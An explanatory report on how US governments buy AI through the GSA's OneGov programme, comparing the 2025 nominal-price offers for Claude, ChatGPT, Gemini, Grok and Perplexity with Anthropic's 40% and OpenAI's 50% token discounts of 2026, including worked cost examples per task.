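# Anthropic's 40% discount for US governments and the competition among AI vendors for government customers, 2025–2026

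## How US governments buy AI through the General Services Administration

On 27 October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced a 40% discount on Anthropic's Claude models. The GSA is the federal agency that negotiates contracts other agencies can buy from. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments can use the discount, and Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) says they need not commit to a minimum spend. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the discount replaced an earlier $1 offer and followed a similar deal with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while Google was still charging 47 cents per agency.

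Anthropic presumably has a reason for giving governments a 40% discount on a product it sells to businesses at full price. That reason bears on what the public will pay once the discount ends, and on how easily an agency could switch vendors after years of building its work around one vendor's models. Understanding either issue requires some knowledge of how American governments buy software.

### GSA and its catalogue

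GSA is the federal government's landlord and central purchasing office. In September 2026, it said it manages about 360 million square feet of property and oversees more than $126 billion in products and services under federal contracts. For AI, it mainly sets up contracts that other agencies use.

Most of these contracts belong to the Multiple Award Schedule, a standing catalogue of commercial goods and services at prices GSA has already negotiated. The catalogue contains millions of items, according to GSA's *Multiple Award Schedule*. GSA (2026) groups them into 12 large categories, and AI is under information technology, with cloud services and cybersecurity.

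A company that wants to sell through the Schedule applies to GSA, which checks its finances, its performance on earlier contracts and its business ethics. GSA says its contracting officers also decide whether the company's prices are "fair and reasonable" by looking at competitors' contracts, past prices and current prices elsewhere. It is easier to identify an inflated price this way than a suspiciously low one. A contract lasts five years, and GSA can extend it three times, for up to 20 years in all.

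The Schedule appeals to agencies because it saves time. GSA has already vetted the seller and negotiated the price, so an agency can skip much of a full procurement. Axios (2025) reported that GSA added Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to the Schedule on 5 August 2025.

### OneGov

Even with the Schedule, agencies spent decades negotiating separate contracts for the same software and often paid different prices for identical products, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. They usually bought through resellers, companies that hold government contracts and use them to sell other companies' products to agencies.

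OneGov is GSA's attempt to change this. When GSA launched the programme in April 2025, it said it would deal directly with technology makers and get standard prices and terms for the whole government. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy”* (2025), saw the launch as a first step in carrying out Executive Order 14271, in which President Trump told agencies to favour commercial products.

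Federal News Network (2025) complained that GSA had celebrated a strategy without publishing one. By the end of the year, GSA had signed 19 agreements and published some of the missing detail. Its *End of Year OneGov Update* explained how vendors could propose an agreement. An offer should cover a widely used product, match or beat every discount then available, and last at least until the end of September 2027. GSA also said it preferred to deal with vendors directly rather than through resellers. The first offers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes the Grok models, predated this guidance and had earlier end dates.

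OneGov uses existing purchasing rules and mostly the existing Schedule, so it is less new legally than the press releases suggest. One reseller executive told FedScoop that a OneGov offer is still "like any other line item" on the Schedule.

GSA argues that the federal government has more bargaining power when it buys as one customer. Federal agencies together spend more than $100 billion a year on IT, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*, and a seller should concede more to a buyer of that size than to a single office. Negotiating once also saves staff time and lets GSA write the same security requirements into every agreement. Patrick Newbold, the chief information officer of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the largest public health insurance programmes, called using OneGov a "no-brainer" because one agency can negotiate for everybody, where 50 might otherwise negotiate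 for much the same thing.

GSA advertises savings of 70% to 90% on tools agencies already use, but some of its discounts are smaller. In August 2026 its list included 20% off Microsoft's Azure cloud service and at most 43% off identity checks from ID.me. It is hard to tell how much of the AI discounts came from GSA's bargaining, because the companies were undercutting one another at the time. FedScoop noted that prices seemed to fall with each new deal.

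In its published answers to common questions, GSA acknowledges that OneGov could reduce competition, disrupt the small businesses that work as resellers and integrators, and face slow adoption if agencies or sellers are unsure how it works. It aims to limit these risks by phasing the change in and continuing to talk to industry. GSA flatly denies that the programme creates lock-in, where the cost of changing vendors keeps a customer with one it would otherwise leave. It argues that agencies still choose their products, and that makers and resellers still compete for each order. That argument is reasonable when an agency is choosing what to buy, but it does not address agencies that have already rebuilt their work around one company's model.

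Mike Horton, a former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation, told FedScoop that putting GSA's contracting officers between an agency and a vendor could make terms harder to enforce. He said a contractor needs a statement of work written for the particular agency. Lawrence Hale, who oversees IT contracts at GSA, replied that GSA is not a middleman for daily support and that agencies still work directly with AI makers. His reply answers the question of daily support, but Horton's concern about enforcement is harder to dismiss, since GSA says it negotiates "accountability" centrally while leaving the day-to-day relationship to the agency.

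### From a negotiated price to a working account

If a federal department wants Claude for its caseworkers, GSA and Anthropic have already agreed on a price and terms. The terms of OpenAI's September 2026 agreement included GSA's own AI conditions, which are meant to safeguard government data.

A company also has to list the product on the Schedule, and despite OneGov's stated aim, that company has usually been a reseller. The $1 Claude offer, for example, was available only through the Schedule contract of Carahsoft, one of the largest government IT resellers. Hale says this is because getting a major maker onto the Schedule takes time, and makers cannot yet do everything resellers do, such as providing staff who have security clearances. The division of labour varies. When the Department of Health and Human Services took up OpenAI's $1 offer, Carahsoft provided the contract and some support,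 but OpenAI trained the users. In November 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, became the first AI company to sign directly with GSA and sell on the Schedule without a reseller.

The department then places an order and pays for it from its own budget. GSA advises departments to start from a specific problem and test the tool with a small group first. Even at a OneGov price, the department must follow the usual ordering rules, which include obtaining quotes and documenting that sellers had a fair opportunity to compete.

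An agency's security officials must approve an AI product before anyone puts government data into it. Much of their evidence comes from FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use. Its three main levels, Low, Moderate and High, correspond to the harm a breach could do. The agency can rely on the FedRAMP review instead of repeating it, but it still issues its own "authority to operate", a formal decision to accept the remaining risk.

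FedRAMP approval is often slow, and FedScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had worked around the delay by partnering with other companies' platforms. GSA began to give AI products priority. GSA (2025) expected the first three to receive Low authorisation in January 2026 under FedRAMP 20x, a newer and faster track. Products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity received it early that year.

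GSA accepts cloud services that are still "in the process" of authorisation, so a vendor can offer a discount on the Schedule before its product is fully cleared. When Anthropic announced its discount, Claude for Government was already authorised at the High level, but Claude Enterprise, the version closer to what businesses buy, was still under review for Moderate. A department would therefore have to check which version its own security staff will allow.

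A OneGov agreement sets a price but doesn't require any agency to buy. In early 2025, for instance, GSA negotiated a temporary 71% cut in the price of Google Workspace, a suite of office software. Substantial spending followed only when the Department of Transportation chose Workspace and signed a five-year contract worth $89 million, which executives at Google and Carahsoft said the OneGov savings had made possible. An agency can also try to negotiate a lower price when it orders.

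Agencies are under some pressure to buy centrally. GSA says an executive order directs them towards centralised contracts for designated common IT needs, and that GSA will track compliance through reporting. This restricts an agency's purchasing method more than its choice of product. Any savings estimate published with a new agreement is therefore partly a forecast of how much agencies will order.

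### Seats, tokens and list prices

AI companies charge governments by the user, by the amount of use, or both. Under seat-based pricing, the customer pays a fixed fee for each user, regardless of how much that person uses the product. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's standard licence fee for the governments covered by its new deal had been $15 per user per month. At that rate, an agency with 1,000 users would pay $180,000 a year.

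Under usage-based pricing, which GSA calls consumption-based pricing, customers pay for the tokens they use. Tokens are units of text roughly the size of a short word or part of one, and the count normally includes both what the user sends and what the model writes back. Summarising a 300-page case file therefore costs far more than answering a one-line question. A software agent that works through files for hours can use more tokens than an office of people chatting with an AI model.

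Vendors calculate discounts from the list price, which is their published price. At 40% off, usage that would cost a business $100,000 costs an agency $60,000. If the agency's usage doubles, it pays $120,000 even with the discount. If an agreement fixes only the percentage, the agency also pays more when the list price rises. GSA warns buyers that usage costs can grow quickly and recommends setting limits and reading the consumption reports.

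### USAi

Agencies can also try several companies' models in one place. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a secure platform with a chat tool, code generation, document summaries, and dashboards that let an agency see how its staff use the tools. The first models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A GSA official told FedScoop that GSA would act as a "curator of sorts", choosing which models to include.

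USAi was meant to let agencies compare products side by side before buying any of them. This is useful because each vendor would rather demonstrate its own product alone, although GSA's choice of models limits the comparison. USAi was free to agencies at launch, but GSA began charging for it in September 2026, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. GSA now presents the service as a way for agencies to hand off routine work. Bracken (2026), in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, describes its plan to handle acquisition and testing and to pass OneGov savings on to the agencies that use USAi.

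### Which governments can buy what

Eligibility varies by offer. The table is based on GSA's *Buy SI* as of 25 November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

| Offer | Eligible governments | Basis of the price | Where to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise (Anthropic) | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial | Tokens, at a discount | Reseller |
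| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial | Tokens, at a discount | Reseller |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | Federal | Flat fee per agency | Reseller |
| Grok for Government Teams (xAI) | Federal | Flat fee per agency | Reseller |
| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | Federal | Flat fee per agency | GSA Advantage!, GSA's online shop |
| USAi (GSA) | Federal | Platform fee plus usage costs | GSA |

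The companies describe their own offers a little more broadly. Anthropic says its discount also covers Claude for Government and the API, which lets an agency's own software call the model. It says agencies can already buy from it directly and will be able to buy through cloud providers in the coming months. OpenAI's agreement also allows sales directly and through cloud marketplaces, and it is open to Congress and the federal courts as well as executive agencies.

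GSA restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 offers to federal agencies, so states and cities had no OneGov price for Claude or ChatGPT until October 2026.

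## The 2025 offers at a dollar or less

OpenAI made the first of the 2025 offers. On 6 August, the day after ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini joined the Schedule, GSA announced that any participating federal agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, for $1 for a year. The price was the same however many people worked at the agency. Josh Gruenbaum, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, encouraged other American AI companies to "follow OpenAI's lead".

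Four competitors had matched or undercut OpenAI's $1 offer by late November. Anthropic matched it within a week, and GSA announced on 12 August that Congress and the courts could have Claude on the same terms as executive agencies. On 21 August, GSA (2025) announced Gemini for Government at 47 cents per agency. Google included its NotebookLM research tool, image and video generation, and tools for employees to build their own AI agents. xAI followed on 25 September at 42 cents, and Perplexity on 19 November at 25 cents. Microsoft also gave agencies a free first year of Copilot, its office assistant, as part of a larger package of software discounts.

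An agency that ordered all five nominal-price products would have owed $3.14. A difference of 75 cents was too small to decide an agency's choice of vendor, so the companies had to compete on other terms. xAI promised engineers to help agencies get started and held its price for 18 months, which GSA (2025) called the longest term of any OneGov AI agreement so far. Perplexity also offered 18 months. GSA (2025) noted that Perplexity's product runs models from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so an agency could try more than one through a single order.

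The table shows how long each offer was meant to last and how the dates changed. The earliest expiry dates for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini come from Clein's *OneGov Unpacked*, which reproduced GSA's list of offers in autumn 2025.

| Product | Price per agency | Eligible buyers | Announced | Original expiry | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI) | $1 | Federal agencies | 6 Aug 2025 | 13 Aug 2026 | Extended to 30 Sep 2026, then replaced by a token discount |
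| Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government (Anthropic) | $1 | Federal civilian agencies, Congress, federal courts | 12 Aug 2025 | 10 Aug 2026 | Extended to 30 Sep, then to 31 Oct 2026, then replaced by a token discount |
| Gemini for Government (Google) | $0.47 | Federal agencies | 21 Aug 2025 | 31 Dec 2026 | Brought forward to 30 Sep 2026, extended to mid-November, then to 28 Feb 2027 |
| Grok for Government (xAI) | $0.42 | Federal agencies | 25 Sep 2025 | 14 Mar 2027 | None |
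| Enterprise Pro for Government (Perplexity) | $0.25 | Federal agencies | 19 Nov 2025 | 31 Mar 2027 | None |

### What the dollar bought

Anthropic's $1 offer gave agencies only Haiku and Sonnet, the small and medium versions of Claude. It left out Opus, Anthropic's largest model when the deal began, so agencies were not testing the best model the company sold. Sonnet was probably good enough for most office work. GSA's announcement had promised "frontier models", the industry's name for the most capable ones, with continuous updates. Carahsoft's *GSA OneGov Initiative*, the reseller's purchase guide, repeats that promise a few lines above the words "Access to Haiku and Sonnet base models only". Carahsoft's *OneGov Initiative*, a web page for the same offer, applies the limit to both Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government.

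The offer was also narrower than its headline, in which GSA promised Claude to "all Branches of Gov". The text below defined the executive branch as "federal civilian executive", and Carahsoft also listed only civilian departments and agencies, which excluded the Defense Department, the largest federal employer. Congress and the courts had to approve the offer for themselves, and GSA told them to order through their own contracts.

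The main limit on OpenAI's offer, stated in GSA's announcement, was that agencies could use its advanced models without limit for only 60 days. After that, according to Carahsoft, they could buy packs of "Advanced Model Units", credits for using those models, at prices that depended on the number of users. Carahsoft described the allowance for the first 60 days as "Unlimited (100M)" units. Any packs an agency bought expired with the $1 contract.

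An agency could pay OpenAI $1 for ordinary chat and much more for heavy use of its best models. The $1 didn't include the API either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is offering ChatGPT Enterprise to U.S. government agencies*. Introductory training was free, but agencies paid extra for a dedicated manager, round-the-clock support, and help lasting five weeks to a year from the consultancies Slalom and BCG.

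Carahsoft told agencies that under OpenAI's terms they would not get a "true-up" bill, which software companies often send when a customer has added more users than it paid for.

Sources differ on who could buy ChatGPT for $1. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* described OpenAI's offer as open only to the executive branch, but under Carahsoft's guide, any department, agency, board, commission "or other body" of the federal government could buy it. Carahsoft took the orders, so its wording is more reliable.

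Google put fewer limits on the number of users. Carahsoft's *Google Cloud Gemini for Government Promotional Offer for U.S. Federal* describes a standard set-up for 1,000 users, with more at no cost during the promotion. Carahsoft also warned that customers "must renew at a per user price" afterwards. An agency that adds 20,000 free users will therefore have to pay for all of them when it renews, unless it removes some first.

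xAI's 42 cents covered everyone in a participating department, agency or bureau. But GSA described the Grok subscriptions aligned with FedRAMP and with the Defense Department's own security levels as an upgrade, with more features and higher limits on use. An agency that wanted to put sensitive data into Grok would presumably have needed the upgrade, for which GSA announced no price.

Agencies that joined late also got less than the promised year. Every $1 ChatGPT contract ended on 30 September 2026, whenever it began, so an agency that signed up in July had less than three months. Claude access also ended on a fixed date.

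It is less clear when Gemini's price ends. GSA listed it at 47 cents "for 12 months", and Khalsa (2026) wrote in *Transforming Federal AI Adoption*, an article on Carahsoft's site, that customers could order until 30 September and get that price for the first 12 months. On that reading, an agency that ordered on the last day would keep the price for another year. But according to Carahsoft's guide, the promotional pricing itself was valid only until 30 September. An agency ordering now can avoid this ambiguity by having the end date written into its order.

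### One dollar per agency or per user

In August 2025 GSA announced Claude at "$1 Per Agency". By May 2026 GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026) listed the price as "$1 per User", and the late August version still did. A department buying Claude for 50,000 employees would pay $1 at the first price and $50,000 at the second.

The price was most likely $1 per agency throughout. Clein's copy of the list from autumn 2025 has Claude at "$1 per Agency", so GSA changed the wording in the following months. Carahsoft, which sold the offer, kept the phrase "Price per organization" when it updated its guide in 2026 with a later expiry date. The simplest explanation is an error on GSA's list, though GSA does not appear to have corrected or explained it.

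The press then repeated the error. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, called the agreement a $1 per user deal, and so did Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, for the trade publication Nextgov. Will was reporting an update to GSA's list, so her article is weak evidence that anyone paid per user.

The agencies got a bargain. At OpenAI's standard government fee of $15 per user per month, licences for 50,000 people would cost $9 million a year.

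### Orders, access and use

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, gave that figure at a conference and said the orders had provided "availability, to about 3.4 million across government", according to GovExec's *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says* (2026). The buyers included the departments of Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State. In September, GSA raised the number of employees with access to roughly 3.5 million.

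The total counts everyone with access, so when a department pays $1 for all its employees, the total includes even those who never open the product. It is also suspiciously large. The federal government has fewer than three million civilian employees, even with the Postal Service, so GSA must be including military personnel or counting some people more than once, perhaps because their agencies ordered two products. GSA has not published a breakdown.

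Figures on use are scarce. An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop in August 2026 that the company had over 1 million users across federal, state and local government (*OneGov AI deals are ending*, 2026). That total includes state and local employees, who were not eligible for the $1 offer. OpenAI also did not define a user, so someone who logged in once might count. Use has still almost certainly grown, since The Decoder put the number of federal employees using ChatGPT at about 90,000 when the offer began.

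Anthropic did not respond when FedScoop asked how many people used Claude under OneGov, and Google sent links to examples of how agencies use Gemini. FedScoop's article says that millions of federal employees "have been using" the three companies' tools, a stronger claim than Smeltzer's figure supports.

Access to an AI tool does not show how many people use it. GSA's own platform, USAi, was still free, but GovExec reported that only several thousand federal employees had used it between August 2025 and May 2026. By contrast, Nextgov reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users. It is not clear that the department bought any of the platform's models through OneGov, so those users can't simply be added to the OneGov total.

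The missing usage figures matter because vendors were expected to base their next prices on them. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected companies to look at usage during the promotion and show the government what it had cost to provide. He said he did not think the next price would be $1.

### Renewals and extensions

Gruenbaum called the $1 ChatGPT offer a trial without a long-term commitment, according to The Decoder. In September 2025, GSA officials told MeriTalk that the deals at a dollar or less were temporary, but that they were trying to lengthen the shorter ones so that agencies would not "see OEM creep within their infrastructure". An OEM is the maker of a product, and the officials were apparently worried that a vendor's tools would spread through an agency before anyone had settled a lasting price.

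The vendors published little about what would happen after the offers ended. Google was the clearest, saying that customers would have to renew at a per-user price, but it did not name the price. OpenAI's contracts would not renew automatically. FedScoop took the user tiers in Carahsoft's guide as a sign of OpenAI's renewal prices, but the guide applies them only to extras such as credits and support. Anthropic gave only the date on which access would end. Sharma's *Perplexity Secures Government-Wide Contract to Deliver Enterprise AI* mentions "long-term pricing commitments" without saying what they are.

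In mid-August 2026, three of the offers were due to end within seven weeks, and agencies still did not know what they would pay afterward. Smeltzer said at a forum that some companies had agreed to extend their offers, others were preparing new ones, and prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026). She did not name the companies or say when prices would rise. She added that some agencies had already used the deals to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA.

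By then GSA had moved the expiry dates for the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini offers to 30 September, the last day of the federal financial year. This extended the Claude and ChatGPT offers by about seven weeks but shortened the Gemini offer by three months. GSA had first announced the Gemini offer as valid through 2026, and in May still listed its expiry date as 31 December.

OpenAI was the first to settle on a replacement for its $1 offer. GSA announced on 10 September that a 50% token discount would start on 1 October. A week later Anthropic extended its own $1 offer by a month, to 31 October, and it announced its 40% discount four days before the extension ended. Anthropic's offer had already been interrupted once, when GSA (2026) removed Claude from the Schedule on 27 February after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA restored Claude after a court paused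 that directive in late March.

Google has kept its price at 47 cents. On 17 September, Gemini was the only OneGov deal still due to end that month, and Google extended it before the deadline, but only to Sunday 15 November. Two days after that extension expired, GSA's list showed a new end date of 28 February 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). GSA did not respond to Will's questions and Google declined to comment, so it is unclear what an agency trying to order on the Monday would have been told. Google originally promised the price through 2026, so the two extensions have added two months to that promise.

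Short extensions are awkward for agencies, which plan their budgets well over a year ahead. They also end before September 2027, the earliest end date GSA had asked vendors for. Ideally, GSA wanted offers to last for the rest of the Trump administration.

As of 25 November 2026, GSA listed Gemini at 47 cents until February 2027, and Grok at 42 cents and Perplexity at 25 cents until March. GSA announced Perplexity's offer as lasting 18 months, which would run to May. Either agencies have until the end of March to start an 18-month term, or the offer is shorter than announced. Neither xAI nor Perplexity has extended its offer. Unless they or Google do, these last three offers at nominal prices will close to new orders within about a month of one another.

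## The 2026 discounts on Claude and ChatGPT

Under the $1 offers, an agency paid a small fixed price for ChatGPT or Claude, with no extra charge for ordinary use. Under the agreements that replaced them, it pays for every token, at 60% of the list price for Claude or 50% for ChatGPT. Heavy users will pay far more than before. ChatGPT's larger discount does not necessarily make it cheaper than Claude.

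### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic says this is the first time its government discount has applied to every way of using Claude, including the API. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic gives US governments 40% off Claude in a new GSA deal*, reports that GSA's release of 27 October extended the discount to all Claude models available to the government, whereas the $1 offer covered only Haiku and Sonnet. Availability still limits what agencies can buy. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a list of prices on each cloud platform from 31 August, includes Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud set aside for US government work. It has no GovCloud price for Fable, the most expensive model family Anthropic sells without restriction, so an agency that had to keep its work in GovCloud could not have bought Fable there at any discount.

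When Anthropic announced the discount, it did not yet apply to purchases through cloud providers. The delay affects agencies that build their own tools, since many will want to use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. Both services have FedRAMP High authorisation for Claude, and some models on Bedrock also meet the Defense Department's requirements for sensitive unclassified data. Until the discount covers cloud purchases, agencies using either service presumably pay the ordinary price.

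The discount has no minimum spend, so a town with ten employees gets the same 40% as a federal department. Businesses normally have to negotiate volume discounts, which Anthropic offers case by case to heavy users, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

The agreement lasts 27 months, until 31 January 2029. Anthropic also promised to help agencies put Claude to use through a programme modelled on what it does for private customers, but did not say whether agencies would pay for the programme.

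### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's discount started on 1 October 2026 and also runs for 27 months. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the deal as "free access and 50% off usage". OpenAI waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, but agencies still pay for usage. OpenAI (2026) told government buyers that the deal covers ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API.

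| Term | Claude (Anthropic) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Discount on tokens | 40% | 50% |
| Monthly fee per user | None mentioned | $0, normally $15 |
| Products | Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government, API | ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, API |
| Eligible governments | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial | Federal, state, local, tribal, territorial |
| Where to buy | Directly or from a reseller; cloud providers later | Directly, from a reseller or on supported cloud marketplaces |
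| Minimum spend | None | None |
| End date | 31 January 2029 | 31 December 2028 |
| Most-favoured pricing | None announced | Yes, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Use and savings data for GSA | None announced | Yes, according to Bot Mutiny |
| One-year checkpoint | None announced | Yes, according to Bot Mutiny |

The two offers may differ in whether they charge a fee per user, which is easy to overlook. OpenAI and GSA both say that agencies pay no platform fee for ChatGPT. Anthropic says only that agencies will pay for the usage they consume, and GSA lists the Claude offer as a discount "on tokens". If a Claude contract includes a fee per user, a discount on tokens would not reduce it. A department should confirm whether there is such a fee before it signs.

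On its page for government buyers, OpenAI limits its 50% discount to "eligible first-party usage", which probably means usage that OpenAI bills directly. An agency that gets OpenAI's models through another company's cloud therefore might not get the discount, even though GSA says agencies can order through "supported cloud marketplaces".

The discount also excludes OpenAI's most sensitive security tools. Any government body whose identity OpenAI has verified can use Daybreak Blue, a service for defending computer systems, at half price. Daybreak Red, which supports advanced research into vulnerabilities and how attackers could exploit them, costs the standard commercial price, and agencies must request access.

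### Most-favoured pricing and other protections

Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) reports three further terms from the OpenAI entry on GSA's OneGov page. OpenAI must give GSA most-favoured pricing, meaning prices no worse than comparable buyers get. It must also provide data on use and savings, and the agreement includes a progress review after one year.

These terms are plausible, but GSA mentioned none of them when it announced the deal, and its November list of AI offers gives only the discount and end date. Bot Mutiny had not read the agreement. As of August, GSA kept the detailed terms of OneGov offers in a spreadsheet that only authenticated government users could open.

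Neither Anthropic nor the press coverage of its deal mentions anything similar. Anthropic may have agreed to the same protections without announcing them, as OpenAI apparently did. GSA could clear this up by publishing both sets of terms.

Most-favoured pricing from Anthropic would be useful to GSA because the company had already made a separate deal with California, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives California Government a Discount on Claude* (2026) describes. If a state gets better terms than the federal government, a most-favoured clause gives GSA grounds to ask for the same terms. The strength of that claim depends on which buyers the contract treats as comparable. A vendor could argue that a state that promises a certain volume, or buys a different bundle, is not comparable to an agency that promises nothing.

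The clause would also give governments little protection against a general price rise. If OpenAI raised its list price by 20% for everyone, governments would pay 20% more and still have the best price.

The data requirement may be the most useful of the three. GSA has published almost nothing about how much agencies used the $1 products, and it will need those figures to negotiate the next price. The checkpoint would fall around October 2027, with 15 months left to run. But Bot Mutiny describes its purpose as assessing progress, which is weaker than a right to renegotiate the price.

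### What a percentage leaves open

GSA promised agencies "more than two years of stable, discounted pricing" from OpenAI. The discount is stable, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly promised not to raise its list prices.

It is also unclear which list price the discount comes off. Bot Mutiny noticed this problem in OpenAI's deal, and it matters for Anthropic's too because Anthropic has several prices for the same model. In August, Opus 5 cost $5 per million input tokens with processing anywhere in the world, $5.50 (10% more) with processing kept in the United States, and $6 (20% more) on GovCloud. If the discount comes off the GovCloud price, the agency pays $3.60, which is 28% less than the $5 an ordinary business pays. With processing in the United States, the saving against that $5 is 34%.

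Temporary promotions complicate the comparison further. Anthropic states in its August price list that promotional prices are not list prices. If it offered every customer 30% off a new model for three months, a government with 40% off the list price would pay only about 14% less than other customers, unless Anthropic let it combine the two discounts.

Anthropic lets customers combine some discounts. It charges half price for batch processing, where the customer can wait for the answers. On two marketplace services, Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic calculates the cost at its standard rates for each feature and then applies any negotiated discount. If it treats the government discount the same way, an agency would pay 30% of the normal price for batch work.

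Those two services also make the discount hard to see. Anthropic bills through them in units of one cent and applies a negotiated discount by charging for fewer units. At 40% off, $100 of usage appears on a single line of the cloud bill as 6,000 units instead of 10,000. To check that it got the discount, an agency has to look up its usage in Anthropic's console.

Anthropic's standard prices include charges for things other than tokens, such as $10 per 1,000 web searches and 8 cents for each hour a managed agent runs. Anthropic describes its government discount as 40% off whole products, while GSA describes it as 40% off tokens. These other charges would stay at full price under GSA's wording.

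### List prices and future models

Anthropic revises its list prices often. It replaced its 12 May price list on 27 May and again in August. By early October, Opus 5.5 cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Opus 5. In November, Anthropic also cut the price of its top model by a fifth. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1.

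OpenAI's prices are less well documented. Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, listed GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30 in July 2026. OpenAI says the government deal includes GPT-6 Astra, a newer model.

| Model | List price, input / output | Price after discount, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4.80 / $24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $2.40 / $12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $1.20 / $6 |
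| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.60 / $3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $2.50 / $15 |

*Prices are per million tokens.*

Most of the recent price changes have been cuts. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and Opus 5.5 costs about a quarter of that. But Haiku 3.5 cost 80 cents and Haiku 4.5 costs $1, so a government that switched from the older model to the newer one would pay 25% more per input token, even with the 40% discount.

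Anthropic prices each model separately, and it was still listing Opus 4.1 at $15 in October. An agency that built a tool on an old model and never switched to a newer one would keep paying the old price. Much of the benefit of falling prices therefore goes to agencies that can test and approve new models quickly, which government security reviews tend to make difficult.

Both discounts seem to cover future models, since GSA applies them to "ChatGPT models" and to whichever Claude models are available to the government. The companies still decide which models to make available and on what terms. OpenAI already excludes Daybreak Red from its discount. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, a model it held back for safety reasons, according to Constantin. At least one federal security team has used Mythos, but Anthropic has not said whether the 40% discount applies to it. If companies increasingly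 restrict their most capable models, the discounts could exclude the models agencies want most.

Neither company has said what it will charge when its agreement ends. If both return to list prices, an agency whose use stays the same will pay two thirds more for Claude and twice as much for ChatGPT. OpenAI could also bring back its $15 fee.

Both discounts also end at an awkward time, a few months into a federal fiscal year whose budget agencies will have drawn up long before. President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, between the two end dates, so the next administration may inherit at least one of the negotiations.

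### The cost of a task

To compare the two offers, an agency has to work out what each company would charge for the same piece of work. The charge for tokens is:

**cost = (1 − discount) × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

The part in the second pair of brackets is the list cost of the task. An agency pays 0.6 times the list cost for Claude and 0.5 times the list cost for ChatGPT, so Claude is cheaper only when:

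**0.6 × Claude's list cost < 0.5 × ChatGPT's list cost**

After the discounts, Claude is cheaper than ChatGPT only if its list cost is below about 83% (0.5/0.6) of ChatGPT's. If the list costs are equal, Claude is 20% more expensive after the discounts.

Suppose a caseworker wants a 1,500-word summary of a 300-page case file. At 400 words a page, the file has 120,000 words. Anthropic estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word, so the file is about 160,000 tokens of input and the summary about 2,000 tokens of output.

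| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input at list price | $0.64 | $0.80 |
| Output at list price | $0.04 | $0.06 |
| List cost | $0.68 | $0.86 |
| Cost after discount | $0.41 | $0.43 |

Claude's list cost is 79% of ChatGPT's, just under the break-even point, so Claude is about two cents cheaper despite its smaller discount. The discount percentages alone therefore don't determine which is cheaper. OpenAI has newer models than GPT-5.5, so this comparison may not hold for the two companies' current models.

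The choice of model affects an agency's costs much more than the gap between a 40% and a 50% discount. The same summary would cost 20 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and 82 cents with Fable 5.2, so an agency that uses Fable for work Sonnet could do equally well pays about four times as much as it needs to.

An agency's software design also affects what it pays. If its own program asks Opus 5.5 ten separate questions about the case file within an hour and sends the whole file each time, the discounted cost is $4.08. Anthropic also offers caching, which stores the file after the first question and makes it much cheaper to read again. With a one-hour cache, the ten questions cost about $1.18, a saving of 71% on top of the government discount.

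### Why price per token is not enough

The example assumed that both models would use the same number of tokens. In practice they rarely do.

Companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so the same case file can contain more tokens for one model than for another, and price lists don't show this difference. In the example, Claude's two-cent advantage would disappear if Claude's tokenizer split the file into 6% more tokens than OpenAI's did.

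Models also differ in how much output they produce. Many reason through a problem before answering, and the customer pays for that reasoning as output, which costs five times as much as input on Claude. If Opus 5.5 used 3,900 output tokens on the summary and GPT-5.5 used 2,000, Opus would cost more. A user who reads only the final 1,500 words might not notice the extra tokens.

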